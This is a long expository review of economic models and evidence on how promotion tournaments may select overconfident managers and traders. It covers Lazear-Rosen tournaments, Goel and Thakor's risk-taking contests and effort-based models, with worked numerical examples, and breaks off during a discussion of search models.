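# Promotion tournaments and the selection of overconfident leaders and traders

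## Overconfidence, promotion tournaments and the routes to the top

In a promotion tournament, an employer compares several candidates' results and promotes whoever has the best. Economists use this model to explain how large firms fill senior jobs and why those jobs pay so much more than the ones below. More recently, they have used it to explain why the winners may be overconfident. Someone who underestimates risk takes more of it, and so has more very bad and very good results than an equally able rival who judges risk more accurately. An employer who considers only who has the best result will therefore often promote someone who misjudged the odds and got lucky. The same reasoning may apply when banks rank traders by profit or buyers rank AI systems by test score.

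In *Behavioral Corporate Finance*, a review of research on the careers of chief executives, Guenzel and Malmendier (2020) explain that economists long expected firms to screen out biased candidates. Any who slipped through would learn from their mistakes, and boards and markets would remove the rest. These checks should work well against overconfidence. It is costly, because executives who expect too much from a project or takeover will overinvest in it. Outsiders can also detect it from public data. The late-exercise measure, for instance, classes executives as overconfident if they keep valuable stock options long after it would be prudent to cash them in. Boards know their candidates far better than outsiders do. Espitia (2026), in *Confidence and Organizations*, asks why firms would keep hiring people they know to be overconfident when unbiased candidates are available.

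### Three errors of self-assessment

Moore and Healy (2008) distinguish three kinds of overconfidence in *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. Overestimation is believing that one's ability, performance or chance of success is higher than it is, as when a student thinks he answered five of ten quiz questions correctly but answered only three. Overplacement is overrating oneself relative to others, as when a student guesses that her score was the best in the class but half the class beat her. Overprecision is being too sure of one's information or forecasts. For example, a hundred students are each at least 90% sure that they scored below five, but twenty of them scored above five. Overprecise people state ranges that are too narrow and so underestimate risk.

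The three kinds of overconfidence often do not occur together. Moore and Healy explain why with a model of a student who has just finished a quiz. Suppose she had expected everyone, including herself, to score 5 out of 10. She now has the impression that she scored 2, which happens to be right. Impressions can be wrong, so a sensible student moves her estimate only part of the way from 5 to 2. She knows even less about the others, because the quiz may have been hard for everybody or she may just have had a bad day, so she moves her estimate of their scores by a smaller amount. If she is equally unsure about the difficulty of the quiz, her own standing and the accuracy of her impression, then by the rules of probability she should estimate her own score at 3 and everyone else's at 4.

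If the whole class scored about 2, she has overestimated herself and wrongly placed herself below the others. An easy quiz reverses both errors. If everyone scored about 8, she would guess 7 for herself and 6 for the rest. Evidence that managers overestimate their own projects therefore doesn't show that they overplace themselves against rivals. On hard tasks, it may even suggest that they underplace themselves.

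A popular way of measuring confidence also fails to separate overestimating one's performance from being too sure of one's knowledge. An experimenter asks a person whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and then how likely her answer is to be correct. If she gives too high a number, she has made both errors at once, and nobody can tell them apart from her answer. According to Moore and Healy, about 74% of the studies of overestimation used this method.

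Calibration is how closely a person's stated confidence matches how often they are right. Of the claims a well-calibrated person makes with 80% confidence, 80% prove true. Checking this takes many claims, because a single success or failure is compatible with almost any stated probability. A weather forecaster makes enough of them in a season, but a manager who makes one large acquisition in five years does not, which is partly why an employer can have trouble telling a well-calibrated candidate from a lucky one.

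Risk means the spread of possible results around their average, not just the chance of loss. Suppose that one project will earn either 8 or 12 million dollars, with equal chances, and another will earn either 1 or 21 million, also with equal chances. The second earns slightly more on average (11 million against 10) but is much riskier. A cautious manager who understands both will probably take the first. Two other managers might take the second for different reasons. One believes that it will earn 9 or 13 million, which would make it clearly the better project. Her average is correct, but she greatly underestimates the spread, an error called overprecision. The other knows that it will earn 1 or 21 million and likes the gamble. Their employer sees the same decision and result from both, but only the first of these two is overconfident, and only she would change her mind if she learned the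 true spread.

Howes, Urgun and Whitmeyer (2026), in *Delusions of Grandeur and Their Benefits (and Hazards)*, also distinguish beliefs from tastes. The entrepreneurs in their model all search for a good project by the same process, which on average drifts neither up nor down. Each thinks that her own search drifts upwards. She knows that the others think the same about their own searches, and she believes that they are wrong. The entrepreneurs thus show both overestimation and overplacement, but they understand the spread of results correctly, and none needs any special liking for risk. This error differs from that of the manager who expects 9 or 13 million, and there is no reason to assume that the two have the same effect on a career.

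### The rank-order tournament

The standard account of promotion as a contest is Lazear and Rosen's *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts* (1981). A vice-president's salary may triple on the day they become president of a company, and a sudden increase in skill can't explain the raise. Lazear and Rosen argued that the president's salary is a prize. It need not match what the president now contributes, because its purpose is to make everyone in the junior posts work for the chance of winning it.

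In the simplest version two workers compete. Each one's output is

q = μ + ε

where μ is the skill that the worker has built up at some cost and ε is luck, which averages zero. The employer sees q but cannot tell how much of it came from skill and how much from luck. The worker with the higher q gets a fixed prize W₁ and the other gets a smaller one, W₂, however narrow the margin. Each worker goes on building skill until a little more of it would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize:

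C′(μ) = (W₁ − W₂) × g(0)

The left side is the cost of a little more skill. The right side is the gap between the prizes times g(0), which measures how likely the two workers' luck is to be nearly equal. A little extra skill decides who wins only in such close contests. When luck varies widely, close contests are rare, so the employer must widen the gap between the prizes to get the same effort. If luck is normally distributed, the gap must double when the standard deviation of luck doubles.

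The two workers face the same costs, so they build the same skill and each has an even chance of winning. Only ε then determines which of them becomes president and which becomes vice-president. Lazear and Rosen let ε include lasting ability that becomes apparent only slowly, so winning can be some evidence of talent, but the employer cannot tell such talent from luck.

Firms often use promotion tournaments, crude as they are, because they have no better method. An employer can pay sales staff by the sale, but a chief executive's worth lies in their effect on the whole company's profits, and no board can try out every candidate in the job. It has to judge them by how they did in lower posts, where it is easier to rank candidates than to measure how good each one was. Comparing candidates also removes the effect of luck they all share, such as a bad year for the industry.

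Lazear and Rosen keep overconfidence out of this model by assuming, in a footnote, that workers cannot choose the spread of their luck. Real managers often can, as with the two projects above. Suppose that five of ten equally able candidates take the project that earns 8 or 12 million and the other five take the one that earns 1 or 21 million, and that each project succeeds or fails independently. The best result will belong to one of the risk-takers 31 times out of 32. The worst result will nearly always belong to one of them too, but it does not affect who is promoted.

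Large companies have many candidates and few top posts. Guenzel and Malmendier give figures for the United States in 2015. Of roughly 52 million employees at private firms with at least 100 staff, about 9% were first- or mid-level managers and 2% were senior managers, meaning people within two reporting levels of the chief executive. The heads of listed companies made up 0.002% of the country's labour force, or one person in 50,000. (The last figure has a larger base than the other two, so the three are not successive odds of promotion.)

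A small advantage can compound over several rounds of promotion. In a hypothetical firm where a fifth of junior staff are overconfident and are one and a half times as likely as the others to win each promotion, they would hold about 46% of the posts after three promotions. Guenzel and Malmendier argue more generally that if promotion favours a bias at every level, the bias should become more common towards the top, and the board will be choosing a chief executive from candidates who are already disproportionately overconfident.

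### Four routes to an overconfident top

If a researcher finds that chief executives are more overconfident than other people, selection of this kind is one of at least four possible explanations.

The selection effect is that overconfident people are common at the top because promotion contests favour them. This may happen unintentionally, as in Goel and Thakor's 2008 model, when a board rewards results and overconfident candidates have the extreme ones. A board may also choose overconfident people on purpose. In Espitia's example, a manager who must decide how to reward or dismiss subordinates is too reluctant to punish poor work. A well-calibrated manager would respond too weakly to signs of failure, while an overprecise one reads more into the same signs and acts on them, as the chief executive wants. Directors may also be biased themselves and favour candidates who think as they do.

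The learning effect runs in the other direction, with success making people at the top overconfident. People tend to credit themselves with their successes and blame circumstances for their failures. A manager who reasons this way sees a run of lucky results as proof of skill. Gödker, Odean and Smeets (2026) study a related process among investors, who may judge their ability by how often they have sold at a gain.

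Overconfident people may also be common among winners because they enter contests more often. Adam Smith described this entry effect in 1776, in a passage that Howes and colleagues quote. He wrote that the law was a lottery with poor odds, and that people crowded into it anyway, partly from a desire for reputation and partly from confidence in their own abilities and luck. On this account, the winners are overconfident because nearly all entrants are, even if the contest itself does not favour overconfidence.

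Finally, the incentive effect leads contestants to take more risk because the prize rewards it, whatever they believe about themselves and even if they know the odds. In Lazear and Rosen's model, workers could choose only their average output. Hvide (2002), in *Tournament Rewards and Risk Taking*, let them choose its spread as well and concluded that they would take excessive risks and make little effort. An observer who infers such workers' beliefs from their gambles may wrongly conclude that they are overconfident.

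Each route, working alone, would leave a different trace:

| Route | Winners and losers before the contest | Winners after promotion | What an experimenter could change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection by results | Winners are more overconfident than equally able losers | No change | Give all candidates the same risk, and the overconfident lose their advantage |
| Learning | No difference | Overconfidence rises | Hand out success by lot, and the lucky still become overconfident |
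| Entry | No difference among entrants, who are more overconfident than people who stayed out | No change | Make everyone enter, and winners are no more overconfident than anyone else |
| Incentive | No difference | No change in beliefs | Shrink the prize, and risk-taking falls while forecasts stay as accurate as before |

If all candidates bore the same risk, a board that valued overconfidence itself would still choose overconfident people, so equalizing risk also helps to distinguish deliberate selection from accidental selection.

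Evidence that future chief executives were already overconfident before their promotion is weaker evidence of selection than it seems. A candidate for the top job has usually won several earlier contests, and those wins may have made her overconfident. To separate selection from learning, a researcher needs a measure of confidence from before the results that earned the promotion, and ideally from before the first success. Executives should also be compared with people who competed for the same post and lost, because a comparison with the general public mixes the effect of selection with differences in who enters the competition.

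### What theory, experiments and records can show

Theorists can prove that a route to the top is possible and identify the many conditions it depends on. In Goel and Thakor's model, managers compete by choosing how much risk to take, and overconfident managers underestimate that risk. In *Are Overconfident Workers More Likely to Win Bonuses or Be Promoted?* (Santos-Pinto, 2022), workers compete through effort, and an overconfident worker's chance of promotion depends on how much he overestimates what his effort produces. Overconfidence may not even increase risk-taking. In *Risk Taking and Effort Provision in Tournaments with Overconfident Players* (2025), contestants who wrongly believe they are the favourite may play safe, as a real favourite would. Theory alone cannot establish which of these contests resembles a career at a bank or a car maker.

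Experimenters can make the changes in the table's last column. They can ask people for forecasts before anyone has won anything, choose the winners by lot, and either compel everyone to compete or let them choose. These experiments are less realistic, though, because a participant who plays for a small sum over an afternoon has no reputation to lose and no twenty-year record.

Company and trading records cover real careers with real money at stake, sometimes over decades. They seldom include people's beliefs, so researchers have to infer confidence from behavior, which may instead reflect a liking for risk, a badly designed contract or good private information. Researchers can't observe ability any more easily than boards can. Records also tend to overrepresent winners, because the manager who took the 1-or-21 project and got the 1 may have left the firm before anyone measured her confidence.

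## Theory: contests in which candidates choose how much risk to take

*Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) presents the best-known model of how promotion can favour overconfident managers. A firm's board must choose a chief executive from n managers who differ in ability but look equally promising to the board. Each manager runs a project and privately decides how risky it will be. Greater ability raises the project's average payoff, and greater risk spreads the possible payoffs further apart. The board then promotes the manager whose project earned the most.

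If all n managers take the same risk, each wins with probability 1/n. Goel and Thakor's Lemma 1 is that a manager who takes more risk than the others has a better chance. To win, she has to beat all her rivals, and a middling result almost never does. With 19 rivals, a result that beats any one of them half the time beats them all about once in 500,000 contests. A result that beats any one of them 90% of the time beats them all in 13.5% of contests. If she swaps a certain middling result for an even gamble between that very good result and a very bad one, her chance of promotion rises from almost zero to almost 7%. The risk of a very bad result barely reduces her chance, because she would almost certainly have lost with the middling result too.

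Managers can work this out, which leads to Proposition 1. They are risk-averse and would keep their risk low if no promotion were at stake. The chance of promotion makes extra risk worth taking, so they all raise their risk to a common level, R*. Because they all take the same risk, each again has a 1/n chance of promotion. This is the incentive effect, and it does not require overconfidence.

Propositions 2 and 3 concern a manager who underestimates risk. When the true risk is R, she believes it is R/C, where C is greater than 1. This error is overprecision, and she need not also overrate her ability or the project's average payoff. Like everyone else, she aims for a risk of R*, but the project she picks has a true risk of C × R*. If C is 1.25 and R* is a standard deviation of $4 million, she picks a project with a standard deviation of $5 million, believing it is $4 million. She therefore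 takes more risk than her well-calibrated rivals and, by Lemma 1, wins more often than they do.

A smaller prize would lower R* and make everyone more cautious, but she would still take C times as much risk as her rivals. If all the candidates were equally able and risk only scaled the random part of their results, her chance of winning would stay the same, because it would depend only on the ratio of her risk to theirs. In this model, a firm can't remove the selection effect just by reducing the prize.

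### Twenty managers and four possible results

Goel and Thakor illustrate the argument with 20 managers whose projects can have four results. A manager can take moderate or high risk:

| | Lowest result | Second-lowest | Second-highest | Highest result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate risk | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% |
| High risk | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |

If all 20 candidates take moderate risk, each has a 5% chance of promotion. If one of them takes high risk by mistake, she gets the highest result a quarter of the time. In 83% of contests, none of her 19 rivals gets that result, and when some of them match her, she and they have equal chances of promotion. She therefore wins about 91% of the time when she has the highest result, which contributes 22.8 percentage points to her overall chance. The second-highest result adds only about 2 points, because she can win with it only if every rival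 misses the highest one, and even then she typically ties with about nine of them. She almost never wins with either of the two lower results.

Her total chance of becoming chief executive is about 24.8%, and each rival's falls to about 4%. She is six times as likely to win as any one of them, though she is no more able and her project earns no more on average. She is also 25 times as likely to have the worst result of the four. If a second manager makes the same mistake, each of the two wins about 21.7% of the time, and each of the others about 3.1%.

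Her advantage depends on how many rivals she has. With the same two kinds of project, the chances are:

| Candidates | The one high-risk manager | Each moderate-risk rival |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 41% | 29% |
| 5 | 34% | 16% |
| 10 | 29% | 8% |
| 20 | 25% | 4% |

Against a single rival, high risk gains her nothing. She wins 99.5% of the time with the highest result and 74.5% with the second-highest, but only 25.5% and 0.5% with the other two, and these average exactly 50%. More generally, take an even gamble between a result that beats any one rival with probability p and an equally bad one that beats them with probability 1 − p. Against k rivals it wins with probability

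½ × [pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ]

Against one rival, the candidate's chance of winning is always ½. Against two, it is ¼ when p is ½ and approaches ½ as p approaches 1, so a wider gamble improves the candidate's chance. A board choosing between two finalists on one round of results would therefore not favour the overconfident one if good and bad luck are equally likely. Most large firms have many more than two candidates, at least in the lower ranks.

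With enough rivals, a risk-taker can win even if she is worse at the job. *A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) describes a 1991 model by the organization theorist James March in which firms compete for first place. As the number of competitors grows, a firm's average performance matters less and less, and the winner is likely to be the firm whose performance varies most. The same happens among the 20 managers. Suppose the four results are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4 million dollars, and the high-risk manager's chances of getting them are 40%, 30%, 15% and 15%, respectively. Her project earns 2.05 million on average, while each rival's earns 2.5 million. She still wins 15% of the time, more than three times as often as any one rival.

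### Illustration: three rounds of promotion

An advantage like this compounds over several promotions, even if few managers are overconfident at first. Suppose that 10% of junior managers are overconfident and that at each level they win promotion at 1.5 times the rate of the others. After one round, overconfident managers hold 14% of the posts, after two rounds 20%, and after three about 27%. The constant rate is a simplification, because the ratio depends on the number of candidates at each level and on how many of them take high risk. Among the 20 managers, a high-risk manager's chance rose from about six times a lower-risk rival's to about seven times when a second manager took high risk.

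Guenzel and Malmendier point out that overconfidence is only one of the traits that could spread in this way, since anything that alters a manager's attitude to risk would have a similar effect. Some managers, for instance, apply one company-wide discount rate (the yearly return required of a project) to every project, when risky projects should have a higher rate. Others take more or less risk because of their past experiences.

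### Why a board might promote the top result anyway

In Goel and Thakor's model, the board knows that some candidates may be overconfident, but it still does best to promote the one with the highest payoff. This is partly because the board has to infer ability from payoffs, and overconfidence is uncorrelated with ability, so the winner's overconfidence is not evidence that she is less able.

In the model, some overconfidence also makes a risk-averse chief executive better for shareholders. Shareholders can own stock in many companies, so they want each company to take any project that is profitable on average. A chief executive has only one career and much of her wealth in one firm, so she may turn down good projects because they might fail. If she underestimates the risk, she will accept more of them. Her overconfidence raises the firm's value up to a point, beyond which she accepts so many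 bad projects that the value falls. The board then dismisses chief executives who are far too overconfident or far too diffident, a prediction that can be compared with company records.

An overconfident chief executive differs from one who is merely less risk-averse because she misreads the evidence about a project. Goel and Thakor also predict that overconfident chief executives will spend too little on information.

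Firms may even want overconfident managers when they can see the bias. In *Overconfidence, Compensation Contracts, and Capital Budgeting* (2011), Gervais, Heaton and Odean study a firm that knows exactly how overconfident a manager is and sets his pay accordingly. The firm can invest in a project that either succeeds or returns nothing, and that loses money on average. The manager receives a private signal about it. With probability a, which measures his skill, the signal reflects the project's true prospects, and otherwise it is noise. An overconfident manager believes that his skill is a + b. After a good signal, he thinks that the project will succeed with probability

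φ + (a + b)(1 − φ)

where φ is the chance of success before anyone has a signal. The true probability is the same expression without b. He thus overestimates his skill, and as a result he is too sure of his information.

To illustrate the effect on his pay, suppose the project costs $10 million and has a 30% chance of returning $30 million, so it is worth only $9 million on average. If the manager's skill is 20%, a good signal raises the chance of success to 44% and the project's value to $13.2 million. The firm wants him to invest if and only if the signal is good. It offers him safe pay if he leaves the project alone, the safe pay plus a bonus if the project succeeds, and nothing if it fails. He is risk-averse, so he values each dollar of bonus at 80 cents. To accept the job, he must expect a package worth $100,000 to him.

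A well-calibrated manager with safe pay of $100,000 will risk it only for a bonus of at least $159,000. One who believes that his skill is 30% thinks that the project will succeed 51% of the time, and a bonus of $120,000 is enough for him. Both make the same investments, but the second costs the firm less:

| Skill he believes he has (true skill 20%) | Safe pay | Bonus | Average cost to the firm | True worth to him | True worth to him if two firms bid |
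|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $100,000 | $159,000 | $104,000 | $100,000 | $921,000 |
| 30% | $100,000 | $120,000 | $99,000 | $96,000 | $929,000 |
| 50% | $50,000 | $354,000 | $88,000 | $79,000 | $858,000 |

The manager in the last row is so sure of earning the bonus that the firm can halve his safe pay. He too believes his package is worth $100,000 to him.

Gervais and colleagues find that when the manager's outside options are fixed, the firm's value keeps rising as he becomes more overconfident. Moderate overconfidence is best for the manager himself, and only when firms compete for him. Guenzel and Malmendier instead summarize the model as one in which moderate overconfidence is best for shareholders. If two identical firms competed for the manager, they would bid until he received the whole expected gain from his work, $960,000 in this example. The last column of the table shows what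 that offer is really worth to him. A mildly overconfident manager needs less of it as a bonus and gets more as safe pay. Because he is risk-averse, this leaves him slightly better off than a calibrated manager. An extremely overconfident manager prefers the offer with the huge bonus and ends up worse off.

These results support hiring overconfident managers deliberately, but they don't fully justify promoting them by accident, because a board that cannot see the bias cannot adjust the contract to it. Gervais and colleagues show that, under a contract that ignores the bias, overconfidence makes a skilled manager's investment decisions better and an unskilled manager's worse. Suppose the manager's true skill in the example is only 2%. Even after a good signal, the project is worth $9.42 million, so investing loses $580,000 on average. With safe pay of $100,000 and a bonus of $159,000, a calibrated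 manager would refuse the project, but one who believes his skill is 20% would go ahead.

Gervais and colleagues also expect overconfident managers to work harder at investigating projects, because they overrate what they will learn. This seems to contradict Goel and Thakor's prediction that they will spend too little on information. Both could be right, because managers have less reason to investigate when they overrate what they already know and more when they overrate what their research will tell them. Gervais and colleagues also predict that highly overconfident managers will be drawn to risky, fast-growing firms, which offer larger bonuses. Overconfident chief executives could therefore be common in the records of such firms even if no promotion contest had favoured them.

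### When the best result is a bad sign

Shareholders benefit from Goel and Thakor's contest only if the best result is good evidence of ability, and sometimes it isn't. Liu and Tsay describe a 2012 model by Jerker Denrell and Chengwei Liu in which success depends partly on merit and partly on how strongly circumstances amplify early luck. People differ more in this amplification than in merit, so the people at the very top tend to be those whose early luck was amplified most, and the people just below them have higher expected merit.

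Liu and Tsay cite pop music as an example. In an analysis of 8,297 acts on the American Billboard chart between 1980 and 2008, acts with a top-20 hit could expect their next single to reach only about 40th to 45th place. Acts that had peaked between 22nd and 30th had the best prospects for their next single. Word of mouth makes popular songs more popular, but success may not build on itself this way for a project inside a firm, so the pattern may not apply to managers.

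Differences in risk-taking could have a similar effect within a firm, even if overconfidence and ability are unrelated. Suppose ability and luck both follow bell curves, and for calibrated managers luck varies as widely as ability. A fifth of the managers are overconfident, and their luck varies either 1.5 or 3 times as widely. The table shows the ability a board should expect from a manager with a given result. All figures are in standard deviations of ability, with the average manager at zero.

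| Result | Expected ability if the overconfident take 1.5 times the risk | Expected ability if they take 3 times the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 1.32 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 1.84 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 2.01 | 0.62 |

If overconfident managers take 1.5 times as much risk as the others, the board is right to promote the manager with the highest result. If they take three times as much, the board should prefer a manager with a result of 3 to one with a result of 5, because a result of 5 comes from an overconfident manager 94% of the time, and such managers' results are mostly luck. The manager with a result of 5 is still probably abler than average, so the contest is better than choosing at random. Even when overconfidence and ability are uncorrelated, then, promoting the manager with the highest result is the best choice only if the overconfident take no more than moderately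 greater risks than everyone else.

Extreme results can be a poor guide to skill even if everyone takes the same risk. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, consider luck with a "long tail", where extreme luck is much more common than under a bell curve. In their model, half of the firms are skilled, and skill adds one point to a firm's performance. If luck follows a standard bell curve, 94% of the firms that score above 3 are skilled. In their main long-tailed example, the figure is 59%, and it drops to 53% among firms that score above 10. They prove that the share of skilled firms approaches the original 50% as the threshold rises only when luck is long-tailed, in which case a board that promotes on extreme results is close to choosing at random.

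A board that understands all this might stop promoting the candidate with the best result. *Too Good to Be True?* (Espinosa and Ray, 2023) models an employer deciding whether to keep an agent who knows his own type and can make his results noisier, perhaps at some cost. The employer distrusts extreme results in either direction and keeps the agent only if his result falls in a middle range. The model covers a single agent rather than a contest, but a board could similarly look harder at a candidate whose results seem too good.

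Many employers appear to do the opposite. Guenzel and Malmendier cite a 2019 study by Benson and colleagues of 214 sales firms, which chose managers mainly for their current sales and gave less weight to the traits that predict good management. The firms may have had sensible reasons, such as keeping sales staff motivated with a rule everyone understands. But such a rule also favors anyone who takes more risk.

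### The conditions that carry the result

Goel and Thakor's result requires more than two candidates, risk that the board cannot see, a single round of results, and no penalty for heavy losses along the way. If the board could see the risks, it could discount results accordingly. In the firm where overconfident managers take three times the risk, a result of 5 from one of them implies an expected ability of 0.5, while a result of 3 from a calibrated manager implies 1.5. A board that knew which manager was overconfident would therefore choose the calibrated one, despite the lower result.

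More rounds of results also help, as long as each brings fresh luck. If luck in one year varies three times as widely as ability, its average over ten years varies only about as widely as ability. An overconfident manager's record would still vary more than a calibrated one's, but ability would count for much more in both. Denrell and colleagues find the same in simulations of 50 firms, half of them skilled at the start, in which the worst-performing tenth leave each period and new firms replace them. The share of skilled firms keeps rising if firms draw new luck every period, even when luck is long-tailed. But if each firm keeps the long-tailed luck it started with, the share rises at first and then falls back towards half. A manager whose lucky first posting led to a series of better ones has this lasting kind of luck, and a longer record would not reveal it.

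The advantage of overconfident candidates also depends on their results being independent of one another. Suppose 5 of the 20 managers in Goel and Thakor's example take high risk. If their projects succeed or fail independently, one of the five wins the promotion about three-quarters of the time. If they all make the same bet and get the same result, one of them wins only about a third of the time, which is not much more than their one-quarter share of the candidates. Overconfident traders who all buy the same kind of mortgage bond would be in the second situation.

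Dismissal for heavy losses can remove the high-risk manager's advantage. Suppose the firm fires anyone who has the lowest of the four results in any year and promotes someone on the results of the fifth year. A moderate-risk manager has a 96% chance of lasting the first four years, but a high-risk manager has only a 32% chance. The high-risk manager's overall chance of promotion falls from 24.8% to 7.9%, against 4.8% for each rival. If the contest comes after six such years instead of four, her chance is about 4.5% and each rival's is about 5%. Overconfident managers should therefore do best where promotion comes quickly, or where large losses are so rare that most of these managers are promoted before they suffer one.

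## Theory: contests decided by effort, persistence and willingness to compete

In Goel and Thakor's model, overconfident managers win promotion because they take more risk. In many jobs, though, candidates have little control over risk and can decide only how hard to work, how long to keep trying, or whether to compete at all. Overconfidence affects each of these decisions differently, and in some contests it makes a candidate less likely to win.

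### Overrating one's own effort

Santos-Pinto studies two equally able workers who compete for one promotion. Each worker's output is effort plus luck, as in Lazear and Rosen's model. One worker judges himself correctly. The other believes that his output will be

Q̃ = λa + ε

where a is his effort, ε is his luck and λ is greater than 1. If λ is 1.5, he thinks that he achieves in ten hours what takes his rival fifteen. Because he judges his rival correctly, he both overestimates himself and overplaces himself. He makes no mistake about luck, so he is not overprecise.

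He chooses his effort by Lazear and Rosen's rule, but with his mistaken view of his output:

c′(a₁) = λ × g(λa₁ − a₂) × Δu

Here a₁ is his effort, a₂ is his rival's, and Δu is how much better winning is than losing. The term g(λa₁ − a₂) is how likely he thinks a close finish is. Overconfidence changes the right-hand side in two ways. He thinks each hour achieves more, which is a reason to work harder. But he also thinks he is ahead, so a close finish seems less likely and he has less reason to push himself. A slightly overconfident contestant works harder than his rival and wins more often, while a very overconfident one eases off and usually loses, though he still expects to win.

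An underconfident worker thinks that each hour achieves little and that he is too far behind for a little more work to matter. Both beliefs reduce his effort, so he always works less than a calibrated rival and wins less than half the time.

To illustrate, suppose that luck follows a bell curve and the cost of effort rises with its square. Suppose also that the prize would lead two calibrated workers each to put in enough effort to raise their own performance by one standard deviation of the difference in their luck. The table sets that effort at 100.

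| λ | His effort | Calibrated rival's effort | His true chance of winning | The chance he expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39 | 89 | 31% | 25% |
| 0.8 | 74 | 97 | 41% | 35% |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.2 | 113 | 99 | 55% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 115 | 99 | 56% | 77% |
| 2 | 106 | 100 | 53% | 87% |
| 3 | 86 | 99 | 45% | 94% |
| 4 | 71 | 97 | 40% | 97% |

His effort peaks when λ is about 1.4. Santos-Pinto's 2022 paper treats this peak as the point beyond which he becomes the likely loser, but in the example he is still ahead there. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2024), in *How Confidence Heterogeneity Shapes Effort and Performance in Tournaments and Contests*, give the exact cut-off. Against a calibrated rival, it is the value of λ above 1 at which

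λ × g((λ − 1)a*) = g(0)

where a* is the effort of two calibrated workers. In the example, the cut-off is about 2.3. If luck mattered more, so that their effort added only half a standard deviation, it would be about 4.5. Very overconfident workers therefore do better where results are noisy.

Overconfidence raises this worker's chance of winning to 57% at most. His advantage is small compared with the high-risk manager's in a field of twenty, but he has it against a single rival, where extra risk gained her nothing. Employers may also benefit, since the two workers together produce more than two calibrated workers would when λ is 1.5, although they produce less when λ is 3. The calibrated worker gains from a very overconfident rival, because he wins more often while working slightly less. If he does not know about his rival's bias, he keeps his effort at 100, but the favourite is the same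 as when he does know.

### Other mistakes about effort and ability

A worker may instead believe that he has a head start, without thinking that each hour of his work achieves more. Santos-Pinto finds that this kind of overconfidence always hurts his chances, because it gives him a reason to relax and no new reason to work. If the worker in the example imagines a head start of one standard deviation, he cuts his effort to 74 and wins 41% of the time, though he expects to win 78%.

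The rules of the contest matter too. In a Tullock contest, each person's chance of winning equals their share of the total effort. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris cite a 2011 model by Ludwig and colleagues in which a contestant who underestimates the cost of effort always works harder than an equally able rival and wins more often. Overrating what effort achieves has the opposite effect in this contest. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris's equations imply that, if two contestants are equally able and neither underrates what their effort achieves, the one who overrates it less always has the better chance. If effort has a constant cost per unit, someone who thinks his effort is twice as effective as it is wins 48% of the time against an equally able rival who judges his own effort correctly.

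The less able contestant can be more likely to win, either because he is moderately overconfident and works harder or because his abler rival is so overconfident that she barely tries. An employer who promotes the winner may therefore choose the less able person even if nobody has taken unusual risks.

Jacober and Santos-Pinto (2025), in *Less Risk, More Effort*, let two contestants choose both risk and effort. Calibrated contestants both choose high risk and work little, as in Hvide's model. If each contestant imagines he has a large head start, both choose low risk to protect it. In one example, where the safe project has a standard deviation of 2 and the risky one 4, both switch to the safe project once each overrates his own ability by about 1. The switch also makes effort matter more to the outcome, so they work almost twice as hard as calibrated contestants. An overconfident contestant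 still does worse against a calibrated one, because he works less. With two contestants and normally distributed luck, only the combined spread affects their chances, so it makes no difference which of them takes the risk.

The switch to safe projects is consistent with Goel and Thakor's model, in which managers underestimate the spread of results and compete in larger groups. A firm's records could include both kinds of manager, and a measure that grouped them together might show no effect on risk-taking.

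### Effort that builds skill

Hard work can also lead to promotion by making people better at their jobs. Bastani, Giebe and Gürtler (2025), in *Overconfidence and Gender Gaps in Career Outcomes*, model two junior workers whose abilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Neither knows his own ability, but one is overconfident and thinks his is probably high. In their main example, he expects it to average two-thirds, when the true average is one-half.

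Output depends on ability multiplied by effort, so an hour's work yields more from an abler person (economists call effort and ability "complements" in this case). An overconfident worker overestimates his ability and therefore what an extra hour will yield, so he works harder. His employer knows about his bias and can work out his true ability from his output, so the bias doesn't make him look more talented. But the extra work teaches him lasting skills, which help him win promotion because the employer promotes whoever will be more productive in the next job.

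In the main example, the overconfident worker works about 5% harder than his rival and wins promotion 53.2% of the time, though he expects to win about 70% of the time. His ability averages 0.656 when he wins, and his rival's averages 0.677 when she wins. His extra skills decide close cases in his favour, so she must be clearly abler to beat him. Counting both ability and acquired skill, he is still slightly more productive after promotion than she would be (1.305 against 1.294), so the employer is right to promote him, which is not always true of a lucky risk-taker.

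In this example, he also earns more than she would at either level, but only by about 0.1%. Allowing for his effort, he is slightly better off than if neither worker were overconfident. If workers learned only a quarter as much from their work, his chance of promotion would fall to 51.1%, and his gain would not quite make up for the extra effort.

If output is the sum of ability and effort (the two are "substitutes"), an hour's work adds the same amount to anyone's output. Bastani and colleagues find that both workers then exert equal effort and have equal chances of winning. This seems to conflict with Santos-Pinto's finding that a worker who imagines he has a head start works less hard. The difference comes from how ability and luck are distributed. When ability is spread evenly, a worker who thinks he is near the top expects as many close rivals as one who thinks he is average. When ability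 follows a bell curve, the worker who thinks he is near the top expects fewer close rivals, so he has less reason to work.

The even spread also explains why the worker never becomes too overconfident to work hard when effort and ability are complements. Bastani and colleagues acknowledge that he might work less than his rival if high ability were rare enough, though they consider that case less natural. Exceptional ability probably is rare in many jobs, so their conclusion that overconfidence leads to promotion is safer for mild overconfidence than for extreme overconfidence.

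Most careers involve more than one contest, and an early win can change how overconfident someone is. Santos-Pinto and Sekeris (2026), in *Success, Learning, and Overconfidence in Elimination Contests*, study a newcomer who must win two rounds. Winning the first makes him more overconfident if he was unlikely to have high ability, and less overconfident otherwise. For example, suppose that highly able people are twice as likely as others to win the first round, and that a newcomer has a 10% chance of being highly able but thinks it is 20%. After he wins, the true chance is 18% and his estimate is 33%, so his error has grown from 10 percentage points to 15. If the figures had started at 70% and 80%, they would rise to 82% and 89%, and his error would shrink to about 7 points. Overconfidence can also raise his effort in both rounds, so selection and learning may act together in the same career.

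### Searching for longer

In Howes and colleagues' model, an entrepreneur pays to keep searching while her project gets better or worse at random. When she stops, she can use the best version she has found, even if the current one is much worse. She can therefore tolerate some decline, but she quits when the current version falls so far below her best that beating it would probably require paying for a long search.

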